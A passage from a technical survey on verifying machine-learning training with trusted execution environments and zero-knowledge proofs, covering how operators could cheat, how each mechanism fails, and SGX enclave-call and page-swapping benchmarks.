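Integrity can also depend on ordinary application secrets, such as session keys. Some systems check an attestation once, when a connection opens, and then trust whatever arrives over the encrypted link. An operator who extracts the session key can send results from other software over that link without forging an attestation. Guo and colleagues propose "exclaves", execution environments that protect only integrity. Software in an exclave manages no secrets and the signing key never leaves the hardware, so reading the memory doesn't help an attacker forge anything. Supporting exclaves on existing chips would require small changes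 to proprietary firmware, so the prototype runs on AMD SEV-SNP with slightly weaker guarantees.

### Ten properties of a training run

The table assumes the strongest arrangement, in which training, witness generation and proving all happen inside a TEE that includes the GPU. The attested program checks the data and settings itself and signs its output at the end of the run. The verifier requires both the signature and the proof. An enclave "fails" when the operator can read its memory and forge its attestations. A proof "fails" when a false statement can pass verification or when the proof reveals part of the witness.

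| Property | Supported by | If the enclave fails | If the proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct arithmetic | Both | The proof still establishes it, within the tolerance | The attestation still establishes it, if the program is correct |
| Batches drawn from committed data | Both | The proof of membership remains | The attested program's own check remains |
| Manifest constants and quotas | Both | The circuit's checks remain | The attested program's checks remain |
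| Secrecy from the verifier | Proof | The proof still reveals nothing, but the operator can pass on what it reads | The verifier learns whatever the proof leaks |
| Secrecy from the machine's operator | Enclave | Nothing remains | Intact if only soundness fails; otherwise the operator can also learn from the proof |
| Identity of the unproved code | Enclave | Nothing remains | Intact |
| Unbiased randomness | Neither alone | The operator can choose among seeds, unless an outside source fixes the seed | The enclave still draws the seed, but the host can restart it |
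| Freshness against rollback | Neither alone | Only an outside record of checkpoints helps | Only an outside record or counter helps |
| Truth of the data's labels and licences | Neither | No change | No change |
| Absence of an undeclared run | Neither | No change | No change |

An enclave that leaks but cannot forge, as in the sealed-glass model, keeps the first three properties and the identity of the unproved code, but loses secrecy from the operator. Secrecy from the verifier depends on the proof, because the enclave releases the proof and isolation cannot hide anything the proof reveals.

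### Randomness and rollback

A host can keep restarting an enclave that draws the sampler's seed, but Pass and colleagues describe a protocol that stops the host from discarding unfavorable draws. It is a fair coin toss between a server, whose enclave has a trusted clock, and a client with no secure processor. After two rounds of key exchange, the enclave sends the result to the client over an encrypted channel in round three and shows it to the server only in round four. If nothing arrives by the end of round three, the client tosses its own coin. The server can block the message, but it has to decide whether to do so before it knows the result.

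For training, the auditor could act as the client and receive the seed before the trainer does. But the protocol depends on the enclave keeping the coin secret. If the enclave leaks it early, a server that wants a 1 can block every 0. Each time the server does this, the client tosses its own coin and gets a 1 half the time, so the overall chance of a 1 rises to 75%.

Rollback is a separate problem. In the model of Pass and colleagues, an enclave's memory persists safely between calls, but a real enclave loses its memory when the power goes off. To survive a crash, it encrypts its state and gives the result to the host to store, which is called sealing. The host can later roll the enclave back by returning an old copy, or start two enclaves from the same copy. In the hospital example, a rollback would restore the privacy budget. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*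 (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) describes the resulting dilemma, which is that an enclave loses its state in a crash unless it seals it, but cannot verify that a sealed state is current.

The paper's main example shows how a rollback can expose data in a form of federated learning, in which clients compute model updates on their own devices and a server adds them up with random noise. The noise in each round is correlated with the noise in earlier rounds. A malicious server can use a rollback to repeat a round with fake clients whose updates it already knows, even though the enclave runs correct code every time. Subtracting those updates reveals information about the noise, which the server can use to recover the real clients' earlier updates.

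A training proof does not prevent rollback. Suppose an operator restores the checkpoint from the end of epoch two, trains epoch three five times, and keeps the version it prefers. Each version has an unbroken hash chain, and the proof for the chosen one verifies. Akgül and colleagues recommend publishing epoch proofs and checkpoint hashes during training so that auditors can follow the run. If a notary accepts only one hash per epoch, the operator can still repeat an epoch before publishing its hash, but can't go back afterwards.

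A hardware counter could also detect old states. However, Intel has deprecated SGX's built-in counter, and Takagi and Hasegawa explain that an enclave cannot easily confirm that an external security chip is in the same machine. In their solution, a random sample of clients checks the server's state each round, which can reduce the chance that a false state goes undetected to about one in 100 million. This suits federated learning, which has many clients, but a single company fine-tuning a model would need another way to detect old checkpoints.

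### Claims that neither mechanism supports

A proved quota is only as reliable as the labels it counts, and signatures from the original source only partly solve this problem. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) built a system that fetches a person's records from a bank or online shop into a TEE, where a language model issues a credential about them, such as evidence of expertise in home espresso. An applicant can't forge the purchase history but can make purchases to influence the result. In tests on real Amazon transaction data, a modest budget shifted the credential's score noticeably. A signed licence record has the same weakness, because the signature shows who granted the licence but not whether they had the right to.

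Proving that no undeclared run took place is harder still. Balan and colleagues observe that a training proof confirms only that a model with the stated history exists. A company could prove the history of one model and serve another through its website. Customers who can't download the weights and compare hashes would need a proof that the answers came from the committed model, but training and inference proofs often use incompatible proof systems.

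Even a customer with the right weights can't rule out an earlier run that influenced them. A company might train a private model on records it has no right to use, have that model write 50,000 synthetic examples, and commit to those as its dataset. The company could carry out every later step honestly. The enclave and the proof cover only computations that someone chose to run through them, so an auditor would need an account of the company's other hardware to establish that no other computations took place.

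### Why integrity and secrecy fail differently

For the properties that both mechanisms support, a false claim passes only if both fail. Let $E$ be the event that someone can forge the attestation and $P$ the event that the proof accepts a false statement. Then

$$\Pr[\text{false claim accepted}] \le \Pr[E \cap P] \le \min(\Pr[E], \Pr[P]).$$

Secrecy works the other way round. The secret is lost if the enclave leaks, event $L_E$, or if the proof leaks, event $L_P$, so

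$$\Pr[\text{secret lost}] = \Pr[L_E \cup L_P] \le \Pr[L_E] + \Pr[L_P].$$

This second inequality is the union bound. As an invented example, suppose that over a model's lifetime there is a 5% chance that someone can forge its attestation and a 2% chance that the proof has an exploitable flaw. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.1%. If the chance of a leak is 5% from the enclave and 1% from the proof, the chance of losing the secret is at most 6%.

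It is optimistic to assume that the two checks fail independently. If one team writes both the circuit and the enclave program from the same mistaken description of AdamW, both checks will approve the same wrong result, and the probability that both fail could be as high as the smaller of their individual failure probabilities. The verifier also has to require both checks, because if it accepts either an attestation or a proof, the failure probabilities add up for integrity too.

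Even with a 6% risk of a leak, an enclave is a large improvement, because without one the operator of a rented machine can read the witness at any time. The union bound is a reason to avoid copying the witness, though, because each additional machine that handles plaintext adds another term. A trainer who spreads the witness over ten provers, each with a 1% chance of leaking it, can add as much as ten percentage points to the risk.

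Integrity and secrecy also differ in whether they can be recovered after an enclave fails. If researchers break an enclave a year after a training run, an auditor can still ask for a proof of that run, provided that a notary recorded the commitments at the time and the trainer kept the data, seeds and checkpoints needed to rebuild the witness. A proof would restore confidence in the result, and the trainer could not produce one for a false claim. A leaked witness cannot be made secret again, because new keys protect only later runs and the operator still has the patient records from the earlier one.

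Breckenridge and colleagues note that a credential from a compromised TEE remains valid however briefly the compromise lasted. In their system, which has no separate proof, they treat the short time that data spend in the TEE as some protection for privacy, but it does not protect integrity. A false property card would likewise keep passing verification until someone revoked it or demanded the proof.

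### Three attempts by the operator of a broken enclave

Suppose a hospital commits to 200,000 records and hires an operator to fine-tune a model on them. A notary has recorded the manifest, which sets a peak learning rate of $10^{-4}$. The operator can read the enclave's memory and forge its attestations, but the hospital's auditor still requires a valid proof.

The operator first doubles the learning rate, perhaps to make the model memorize more. AdamW divides the averaged gradient by its typical size, so a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. At the peak learning rate, it would now move by 0.0002 instead of 0.0001. The proof stops this attempt if its tolerance is smaller than the 0.0001 discrepancy, because the circuit recomputes the update with the declared rate and rejects the step. Forging an attestation for a different manifest doesn't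 help, because the auditor checks the proof against the hash that the notary recorded. If the operator proves an honest run but delivers other weights, those weights won't match the hash of the proved ones.

Next, the operator looks for a favourable seed. In private sampling mode, Akgül and colleagues seed the random number generator with a value that is part of the witness and hidden from outsiders. If the manifest allows the sampler to draw 10% of the records and the operator wants to leave out 60 particular ones, a random seed omits all 60 with probability $0.9^{60}$, or about 1 in 560. Among 1,000 seeds, the chance that at least one does so is about 83%. The operator can find such a seed by running only the sampler, without training a model for each one. The chosen batches come from the committed data and respect the quotas, so the proof verifies.

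The proof could also prevent this if the statement it proves covered how the seed was derived. The trainer could commit to a secret number $k$ before training, wait for a public source of randomness to publish a value $b$, and use $\mathsf{H}(k \,\|\, b)$ as the seed. The circuit would check that derivation. The batches would stay private because $k$ is secret, and the operator would get only one seed for each commitment. To try 1,000 seeds, the operator would have to record 1,000 commitments with the notary, which an auditor would notice.

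Finally, the operator copies the gradients and the batches that produced them. This does not change the computation, so the weights, transcript and proof are the same as they would have been without the theft. The auditor accepts a true statement about the run, even though the operator has stolen its data. A stronger proof system would not prevent this, because copying the data does not affect anything the proof covers.

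### Weak points of the proof

The soundness theorem applies to the circuit as written, which may not match what its designers intended. The most common error is an under-constrained circuit, which omits a condition that an honest prover would satisfy anyway. Tests with honest inputs still pass, so the omission is easy to miss.

Fixed-point multiplication gives a good example. Akgül and colleagues represent a number $x$ by the integer $\bar x$ nearest to $Sx$, where $S$ is a power of two. After multiplying two such integers, the circuit has to divide by $S$. Division is awkward in a circuit, so a common approach is to let the prover supply a quotient $q$ and a remainder $r$ and check that

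$$\bar x\,\bar y = S q + r, \qquad 0 \le r < S.$$

With $S = 16{,}384$, the numbers 1.5 and 0.5 are encoded as the integers 24,576 and 8,192. Their product is 201,326,592, and the correct quotient is 12,288, which represents 0.75. If the developer forgets the condition on the remainder $r$, a dishonest prover can claim that the quotient is zero and the remainder is 201,326,592, and the equation still holds. The prover can choose any other quotient in the same way, so it controls the result of every multiplication that uses this gadget, including those that produce the gradients. Because the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier cannot inspect $r$ and notice that it is out of range.

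Akgül and colleagues estimate a few million constraints for each step of a worked example with one attention block. Most come from repeated templates, so a reviewer doesn't have to read each one, but a mistake in a template recurs wherever that template is used. Balan and colleagues note that users of inference proofs must similarly trust that the circuit faithfully represents the model. A working enclave that recomputes the step would expose a false multiplication that a faulty template let through, which is the best argument for using both the enclave and the proof.

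Approximation tolerances are a weakness even in a correct circuit. Akgül and colleagues accept an updated weight if it lies within a distance $\tau$ of the computed value. An honest prover's rounding errors vary in sign and partly cancel, but a dishonest prover can shift each weight by the full $\tau$ in the same direction at every step. After $T$ steps, these shifts can move each weight by up to $T\tau$, in addition to any effect on later gradients.

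By default, the design of Akgül and colleagues keeps 14 fractional bits, so the smallest difference between two numbers is $2^{-14}$, or about 0.00006. If $\tau$ equals that difference, the prover could move a weight by 0.19 over an epoch of 3,125 steps. Under a cosine learning-rate schedule that starts near $10^{-4}$ and falls to zero, honest training would move a weight by roughly 0.16 at most. The hidden change could therefore be larger than the change from training. A 10% increase in the learning rate would also pass, since the discrepancy of 0.00001 per step is well within the tolerance.

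With 20 fractional bits, which Akgül and colleagues say larger models may need, one unit is about a millionth. The total push shrinks to 0.003, and the circuit detects the 10% increase. This calculation ignores the separate allowance for approximating softmax, which would give a dishonest prover more room. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that tight tolerances make the circuit larger and loose ones weaken the guarantee. A cleaner solution is to define the fixed-point procedure exactly, including each rounding rule and lookup table, so that only one result is correct and the prover has no slack to exploit. The proof would then concern that procedure instead of an idealized AdamW.

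The third weak point is the unproved step from raw data to training set. Balan and colleagues divide this step into selection, such as removing copyrighted or explicit images, and transformation, such as decompressing a JPEG and normalizing its pixels. They know of only one system, ezDPS, that proves two standard techniques for extracting features from data. If an AI classifier did the filtering, a full proof would have to cover its decision on every raw example, including the rejected ones.

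### Enclaves for the unproved steps

Supporters of combined designs can reasonably reply that preprocessing can run in an enclave, with attestation covering what the proof omits. Guo and colleagues attest every data transformation in federated training. Each record ties one transformation to its input, code and output, and an auditor joins the records into a graph that leads from the datasets to the finished model. Their prototype reduced training throughput by less than 12% compared with unprotected training. In a combined design, the last preprocessing record would contain $c_D$, and the training proof would start from that value. The preprocessing program would have to compute $c_D$ with the same hash function and tree layout as the circuit, or the record could not be linked to the proof.

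Using an enclave to attest the data filter covers more of the pipeline than the training proof does, but the enclave is the only check on the filtering. An operator who can forge attestations can skip the filter, sign a false record, and produce a valid proof of training on the unfiltered data. The claim that the model was trained on filtered data is therefore only as secure as the enclave, however strong the training proof is.

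Attested code can also be faulty. A program meant to remove patients' names might look only for capitalized words and miss names typed in lower case. Its measurement would still be correct and its records would still link up, but the missed names would be in the training set. An auditor might notice this mistake by reading the source code. If the filter is a neural network, the attestation identifies its exact weights, but reading them won't reveal which names it misses, so someone has to test it on records like the hospital's.

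## Microbenchmarks of enclave calls and page swapping

Moving a data filter, a sampler or a prover into an SGX enclave slows it down in three ways. The processor encrypts what the enclave writes to memory and decrypts what it reads back. Each call into the enclave (an ecall) or out of it (an ocall) takes thousands of clock cycles. If the enclave needs more memory than the enclave page cache (EPC) provides, the operating system has to swap encrypted pages between the EPC and ordinary memory. Each slowdown has its own remedy, so it helps to measure them separately. Researchers usually report them in clock cycles, and a 3 GHz processor completes 3,000 cycles in a microsecond.

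### Encrypted memory

Enclave data are unencrypted in the processor's caches, so a computation that stays within them runs at full speed. The slowdown comes from accessing main memory. On the first generations of SGX chips, a memory encryption engine fetches a 64-byte line, decrypts it and checks it against an integrity tree, a hierarchy of counters and checksums whose root never leaves the chip. Altering a line in memory, or restoring an old one, therefore causes a mismatch. A full check can take several extra memory accesses, although a small cache inside the engine makes neighbouring addresses faster to read.

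Weisse, Bertacco and Austin (2017), in *Regaining Lost Cycles with HotCalls*, compared access times for enclave and ordinary memory on a 4 GHz Core i7-6700K, a Skylake desktop chip. They removed the data from the cache before each run and ran each test 200,000 times. Loading eight bytes took 400 cycles from enclave memory and 308 from ordinary memory. Reading 2 KB in sequence took 1,124 cycles instead of 727, about 55% longer, and reading 32 KB took 102% longer. Writing 2 KB took 6.5% longer, but this percentage is small because the test also timed the slow flush from cache to memory. Encryption added about 400 cycles to both reading and writing 2 KB.

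The effect on whole programs varies a lot. Intel's engineers put the worst case at roughly 12%, but Weisse and colleagues measured 55% on mcf, a memory-intensive benchmark program. In training, a large matrix multiplication should slow down little because it reuses each number many times while it is in the cache. An optimizer step would probably slow down more, because AdamW reads each weight and running average once and writes back the new value.

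### An ocall from exit to re-entry

Code in an enclave cannot ask the operating system for anything directly, because SGX treats the operating system as untrusted. If the enclave needs the next batch from disk, it makes an ocall:

1. Wrapper code, which Intel's development kit generates, checks the pointers and copies the arguments from the enclave to ordinary memory.
2. The instruction EEXIT switches the processor out of enclave mode. The processor also discards the enclave's entries in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small table of recent translations from a program's addresses to physical ones.
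3. Ordinary code outside the enclave makes the system call and leaves the result in ordinary memory.
4. The instruction EENTER checks the enclave's control structures, saves the outside program's registers and restores the enclave's context.
5. The wrapper copies the result into the enclave, so that the host cannot change it after the enclave has checked it.
6. The enclave resumes work with no address translations. The first time it touches each page, the processor has to look up the address again. It also consults a protected table, the enclave page cache map, to confirm that the page belongs to this enclave and sits at the expected address.

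Published descriptions disagree on which instruction step 4 uses. Weisse and colleagues name ERESUME, while Yuhala, Paper and colleagues (2023) name EENTER in *SGX Switchless Calls Made Configless*. Intel designed ERESUME for returning after an interrupt or a page fault, so EENTER is right for an ordinary ocall. An ecall makes the same two crossings in the opposite order.

The lookups in step 6 happen after the call has returned, so a benchmark that times an empty call misses most of them. *Eleos* (Orenbach, Minkin and colleagues, 2017) points out this indirect overhead and cites an earlier analysis of ordinary system calls, in which the interruption made code run 1.5 to 5 times slower.

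Yuhala and colleagues also attribute the delay to the CPU flushing its caches on exit. That cannot be the whole explanation on the chip that Weisse and colleagues used, where an ocall took 8,314 cycles normally and 14,160 when they flushed the cache themselves. If every exit emptied the caches, the two figures would be about the same. Intel's 2018 security updates do clear the small first-level data cache when an enclave exits, so the two papers may describe different versions of the processor's microcode, the updatable low-level program that implements complex instructions.

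### Where the 17,000-cycle figure comes from

Papers on SGX often give the overhead of a boundary call as 17,000 cycles. For example, *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX* (Kumar, Panda and Sarangi, 2022) states that calling an enclave function typically takes that many cycles, and credits Weisse and colleagues.

Weisse and colleagues timed an ecall to a function that takes no arguments and returns at once. The instruction that reads the processor's clock does not work inside an enclave, so they could time only the full round trip. When the call's code and data were already in the cache, 99.9% of calls took between 8,600 and 8,680 cycles. When they flushed the entire 8 MB last-level cache before every run, calls took between 12,500 and 17,000 cycles, with a median of 14,170. The famous figure of 17,000 cycles is therefore the top of the cold-cache range. For comparison, they put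 an ordinary system call at 150 cycles.

Other measurements are mostly lower. Orenbach and colleagues measured about 3,300 cycles for crossing in one direction and 3,800 for the other, or 7,100 in total. *Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020) reports 7,636 cycles for an empty ecall. Yuhala and colleagues measured about 13,500 cycles for an ocall on a 3.8 GHz Xeon E3-1275 v6.

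Microcode accounts for part of the spread. In *Speeding up enclave transitions for IO-intensive applications*, Svenningsson, Paladi and Vahidi (2021) timed ecalls under successive microcode versions and found that Intel's security updates had made them about 111% slower with a warm cache and 58% slower with a cold one. Applied to the 2017 medians, those increases would give roughly 18,200 and 22,400 cycles, respectively. These estimates are rough because the two teams may not have started from the same microcode. Still, 17,000 cycles is a reasonable planning figure for a patched chip of that era, though not for the reason papers usually give.

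Suppose a training pipeline calls an enclave once for each of a million records, or hands over 1,000 records at a time and makes 1,000 calls. At 3 GHz, the calls alone take:

| Cycles per call | One million calls | One thousand batched calls |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 (slowest with a cold cache) | 5.7 s | 5.7 ms |
| 14,170 (median with a cold cache) | 4.7 s | 4.7 ms |
| 8,640 (median with a warm cache) | 2.9 s | 2.9 ms |

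A million calls in a tight loop would keep the cache warm, so 2.9 seconds is the better estimate for an unpatched chip. Calls separated by long stretches of other work are more likely to run with a cold cache.

Batching calls does not eliminate the time spent copying data. Weisse and colleagues found that passing a 2 KB buffer into the enclave added about 1,200 cycles to an ecall, and passing one out added about 3,000. Output takes longer because the development kit first fills the buffer with zeros, one byte at a time, to avoid leaking old secrets. Declaring the buffer as both input and output avoids the zeroing and saves 885 cycles, even though it copies useless data into the enclave first. At 1,200 cycles per 2 KB, copying 10 GiB into an enclave takes about 2.1 seconds at 3 GHz. Sending it in 5.2 million separate calls would add another 15 seconds, which batching would almost eliminate.

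These figures also help to interpret the 3–6% overhead that Verifiable Fine-Tuning reports, mostly from boundary calls. If that is a percentage of a total that includes proving time, the overhead is at least half a second per training step. That is enough time for about 106,000 empty calls at 14,170 cycles each on a 3 GHz processor. A front end that passes whole tensors should need far fewer. Either the prototype made very fine-grained calls, or copying took much of the time, or the 3–6% refers to training alone.

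### Switchless calls and worker threads

A program can avoid the crossing by leaving a request in shared memory for a thread on the other side. In HotCalls, Weisse and colleagues' version of this, a worker thread outside the enclave repeatedly checks a location in ordinary memory. When the enclave needs a system call, it takes a lock, writes the function's number and a pointer to the arguments, and sets a flag. The worker makes the call and writes back the result while the enclave thread waits in enclave mode. For ecalls, the worker runs inside the enclave instead.

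More than 78% of these calls took under 620 cycles, and nearly all took under 1,400. A million calls at 620 cycles would take about 0.2 seconds at 3 GHz. Svenningsson and colleagues later measured their own switchless calls as about 20 times faster than ecalls with a warm cache, and found that microcode updates had barely affected the switchless calls. The arguments pass through unencrypted memory, as they do in an ordinary ocall.

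The price is processor time. A worker that constantly checks for requests fully occupies one logical core, whether or not anything arrives. Yuhala and colleagues count the wasted cycles over a period of $T$ cycles as

$$U = F \cdot T_{es} + M \cdot T,$$

where $F$ is the number of calls that still cross the boundary, $T_{es}$ is the cost of a crossing, and $M$ is the number of workers. By this measure, a worker is worthwhile only if it eliminates more than $T/T_{es}$ crossings. On their 3.8 GHz machine, with 13,500 cycles per ocall, that is about 281,000 calls per second. A busy network server can come close to this. Weisse and colleagues calculate that a database answering 200,000 requests per second would spend 41% of a 4 GHz core just on ocalls. A training step that takes a second and crosses the boundary a few thousand times is nowhere near it, so batching makes more sense there unless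 the machine has idle cores.

Intel's development kit includes switchless calls, but the developer has to decide in advance which functions use them and how many workers to run. Yuhala and colleagues tested these choices with 75,000 calls to an empty function and 25,000 calls to a slower one. The test took 1.0 second with no switchless calls, 0.9 seconds with only the empty function switchless, and 1.6 seconds with only the slow function switchless, because the long calls kept the workers busy. Under Intel's default settings, a caller that finds all the workers busy retries 20,000 times before it falls back to an ordinary ocall. At up to 140 cycles per retry, it can wait 2.8 million cycles to avoid a crossing that takes about 14,000. Yuhala and colleagues' system falls back immediately and adjusts the number of workers as the program runs.

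Svenningsson and colleagues combine switchless calls with batching. Their library lets a program describe a sequence of enclave functions, including loops and conditions, and submit it as one request. Applying a function to each item of a list this way was about 14 times faster than making a separate switchless call for each item. A training front end could similarly check a batch's hashes, convert its tensors to fixed point and update the hash chain in a single request.

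### One page through a swap

SGX lets a program create an enclave larger than the EPC. The operating system decides which 4 KiB pages stay in protected memory, although it cannot read them. It may evict a page that holds part of a gradient and that the enclave later needs again.

The operating system first marks the page as blocked, so that no processor core can load a new translation for it. It then makes sure that every core that might still hold an old translation has left the enclave, interrupting cores if necessary. Next it executes the EWB instruction, which encrypts the page before moving it to main memory, according to Intel's documentation. EWB also computes a keyed checksum over the page, which goes to main memory too, and records a fresh version number in a slot on another page that stays in the EPC.

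When the enclave next reads the gradient, the address has no valid translation, so the processor raises a page fault, saves the enclave's registers in protected memory and exits the enclave. The operating system learns which page the enclave tried to read, which an attacker can exploit as a side channel, but the processor hides the position within the page. The operating system then finds a free EPC page, or evicts another page to make room, and executes ELDU, which decrypts the gradient, verifies the checksum and compares the version number with the one in the slot. If the operating system supplies an older copy of the page, the checksum is valid but the version number does not match, so the load fails. If the load succeeds, ELDU clears the slot, and ERESUME restarts the enclave at the interrupted instruction.

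Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Regaining Lost Seconds*, report that this return trip takes about 64,000 cycles: 10,000 to exit, 44,000 to load the page and 10,000 to resume. They take the breakdown from earlier studies, made after a security-related microcode update. An ordinary page fault takes about 2,000 cycles. Kumar and colleagues found that evicting a page takes 12,000 cycles on average. Decrypting 4 KiB should take about as long as encrypting it, so the 44,000 cycles probably also include work by the operating system's SGX driver, and perhaps some evictions.

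### A 10 GiB witness in a small EPC

A witness of 10 GiB fills 2,621,440 pages of 4 KiB. If an enclave with a small EPC reads through it once, every page has to come in from ordinary memory:

$$2{,}621{,}440 \times 64{,}000 \approx 1.68 \times 10^{11} \text{ cycles},$$

or about 56 seconds at 3 GHz. The same number of ordinary page faults would take under two seconds. If evictions are a separate expense of 12,000 cycles each, the total rises to about 66 seconds. A prover that goes over the data five times pays this five times. For the 24 GB prover in Verifiable Fine-Tuning, a single pass would take about two minutes, roughly seven times as long as the whole proof of a step takes on a GPU server.

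The estimate fits a direct test by Liu and colleagues, in which a program that read 1 GB in sequence ran about 46 times slower inside an enclave. At 64,000 cycles per page, swapping takes 15.6 cycles per byte. The same read outside the enclave would then be 46 times faster, at 0.34 cycles per byte. At 3 GHz that is about 9 GB per second, a plausible speed for one core reading ordinary memory.

The order of access can matter more than the size of the data. A program that reads in sequence uses all 512 eight-byte numbers on a page before it needs the next page. If it reads the same 1.34 billion numbers in random order with 93 MB of usable EPC, over 99% of the reads need a page that is not in the EPC, and each swap serves a single number. The total is about 28,000 seconds, or nearly eight hours, compared with 56 seconds for sequential reads. A designer should therefore lay out the witness in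 the order the prover will read it, but this is not always possible, because many proof systems use transforms that repeatedly combine numbers from distant parts of memory.

Sequential access also lets the operating system predict which pages the enclave will need next. Liu and colleagues modified Linux to load these pages before the enclave needed them, which avoids the exit and re-entry but not the loading itself. This made benchmark programs 11.4% faster on average. A wrong prediction wastes time, since a page takes about 44,000 cycles to load and the processor cannot interrupt a load that has begun. Their system stops preloading when too many of the preloaded pages go unused.

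### Why the cost jumps at the edge of the EPC

A program can slow down sharply when its working set, the memory it uses repeatedly, is even slightly larger than the EPC. Weisse and colleagues ran libquantum, a simulator of quantum computation that needed 96 MB, in an enclave on a machine with 93 MB of usable EPC. It ran 5.2 times slower than outside the enclave, and they consider swapping the likely cause.

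An extra 3 MB can cause so much swapping when the operating system evicts the least recently used page. Suppose a program repeatedly reads 96 MB from beginning to end. When it reaches the last 3 MB, the system evicts the first 3 MB, which the program needs next. Loading those pages back evicts the 3 MB after them, and so on. Every page has been evicted by the time the program returns to it, even though 97% of the data would fit. With random access, only about 3% of reads would find their page missing.

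Backpropagation lies between the two. It reads the stored activations in reverse order, so the most recent ones are still in the EPC. This helps a model that is slightly too large for the EPC, but with a 10 GiB witness and a 93 MB EPC it avoids less than 1% of the swaps.

Each page fault also causes an exit from the enclave, which flushes the address translations cached in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Kumar and colleagues compared programs with memory use below and above the EPC limit. Above the limit, page evictions rose by a factor of 100, TLB misses by a factor of 91, and cycles spent translating addresses by a factor of 124.

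Orenbach and colleagues show that swapping adds to the delay from boundary calls. A key-value store, a simple database, ran 11 times slower in an enclave with 64 MB of data, which fit in the EPC, and 34 times slower with 512 MB. Their system, Eleos, moves the swapping into the enclave. Code in the enclave encrypts pages, stores them in ordinary memory and checks them when they return, so swapping no longer requires an exit. Eleos also skips writing back unchanged pages, which would suit a training set that the enclave only reads. Together with switchless calls, this cut the slowdown to 3.5 times at 64 MB and 5 times at 512 MB. Liu and colleagues object that the added code enlarges the trusted computing base and takes up space in the EPC, an objection that was stronger when the whole EPC held less than 100 MB.

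### From megabytes to hundreds of gigabytes

Early SGX machines reserved 128 MB for enclaves, of which programs could use 92 to 96 MB. Later ones raised this to 256 MB, with 192 MB usable, according to *Montsalvat* (2023). Intel then redesigned SGX for large servers, as Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, describe; the company had first published the design in 2021. A support page from Intel gives these EPC sizes for each processor, and a server with two processors can have twice as much:

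| Xeon generation | EPC per processor |
|---|---|
| 3rd Gen Scalable | 512 GB |
| 4th Gen Scalable | 512 or 128 GB, depending on the model |
| 5th Gen Scalable | 512, 128 or 64 GB, depending on the model |
| Xeon 6 | 512 GB |

A newer Intel page covering Xeon 6 and Xeon 6+ lists a maximum of 1 TB, with the actual amount depending on the processor model, firmware settings and number of sockets. Even the smallest EPC in the table could hold the 10 GiB witness six times over. The 56 seconds of swapping would disappear if the owner has configured enough protected memory and other enclaves are not using it. Adding pages to a running enclave still requires several context switches per page, so a trainer should allocate the memory before the run begins.

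A larger EPC does not make boundary calls faster, because the processor still has to leave enclave mode and rebuild its address translations. It is hard to say how many cycles these calls take on current servers, because the counts from Weisse, Liu, Kumar and their colleagues all come from machines with small EPCs. Encrypted memory access should be faster on the newer chips, which no longer check an integrity tree, but someone would need to repeat the 2 KB tests on them to find out by how much.

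### The loss of replay protection

Server chips replaced the integrity tree with a deterministic encryption mode called AES-XTS. Intel explains that the tree took up space on the chip and did not expand easily. According to draft Linux kernel documentation that Dr. Greg (2020) quotes in *Document SGX micro architecture and kernel internals*, chips from the Ice Lake generation (3rd Gen Xeon Scalable) onwards lose integrity and anti-replay protection in exchange for an EPC of variable size. To exploit this, an attacker would need a device on the connection between processor and memory.

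With the tree, the processor detects an old line because the counters above it have changed. AES-XTS has no counters, so an attacker can record the encrypted contents of an address and restore them later, and the processor will decrypt them to the old value without detecting the replay. The version numbers that protect swapped pages don't prevent this, because they are also stored in EPC memory that a physical attacker could roll back.

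Intel's descriptions of the larger EPC are not entirely consistent. Its recent page on EPC sizes calls the larger EPC "integrity-protected", but in a response to published attacks, Intel states that this type of encryption gives "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". Both statements can be true if the first refers to software attacks, which the processor's access checks still block. The second is the one to rely on for physical attacks.

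Some newer chips offer a partial replacement. A 2026 document from Intel describes an encryption mode that stores a 28-bit integrity value for each cache line. A random change to a line would pass that check about once in 268 million attempts. In its response to the attacks, Intel says 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6 processors support such a mode, and recommends it against attacks that make two addresses refer to the same memory. But an integrity value alone doesn't show that a line is current, because someone who can restore an old line may be able to restore its old integrity value too. Using a confidential virtual machine instead of an enclave doesn't avoid the problem, since Intel says TDX doesn't defend against physical replay either.

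In a training run, one 64-byte line holds sixteen of AdamW's running averages at four bytes each. An attacker could record that line at step 500 and restore it at step 501. The enclave would then compute the next update from stale averages and sign the result. A training proof that links the optimizer states of successive steps would expose this attack, but not the same attack on the counter that tracks a hospital's privacy budget, because no training proof covers that counter.

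## Prototypes that train or prove inside CPU enclaves

Cycle counts per call or per page don't give the slowdown of a whole training run, which also depends on how often the program leaves the enclave and how much memory it uses. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups built systems that run whole machine-learning workloads inside SGX. Enclaves on their machines had less than 170 MB of enclave page cache (EPC), whereas current server chips offer hundreds of gigabytes, so most of the measurements are out of date. They are still useful evidence of what happens when a workload outgrows the EPC, whatever the EPC's size.

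### Small page caches and large batches

The clearest test is in *Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021), which trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on 32-by-32-pixel color images in a single enclave on an Azure virtual machine with 168 MB of EPC. Compared with ordinary TensorFlow outside the enclave, training took 2.9 times as long with batches of 8 or 16 images and about 17 times as long with batches of 256.

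Training has to keep each image's activations until the backward pass, so a bigger batch needs more memory. Outside the enclave, bigger batches shortened an epoch because the processor could do more work in parallel. Inside the enclave, epoch time fell at first as batches grew, then rose steeply once memory swapping began. Proving the training makes the memory problem worse, because the witness for a step contains the same activations and the prover needs them again after the step is over.

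A bigger batch changes more than memory use, so this test doesn't fully isolate swapping. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2020) came closer with *S3ML*, a system that serves predictions but does no training. They ran MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, in an enclave on a machine with about 93 MB of usable EPC, and sent it a steady stream of requests. Without changing the classifier or the requests, they then started a second enclave that only read its own pages repeatedly, which pushed the classifier's pages out. Latency jumped when the second enclave started and fell back when it stopped, and the same thing happened when they repeated the test.

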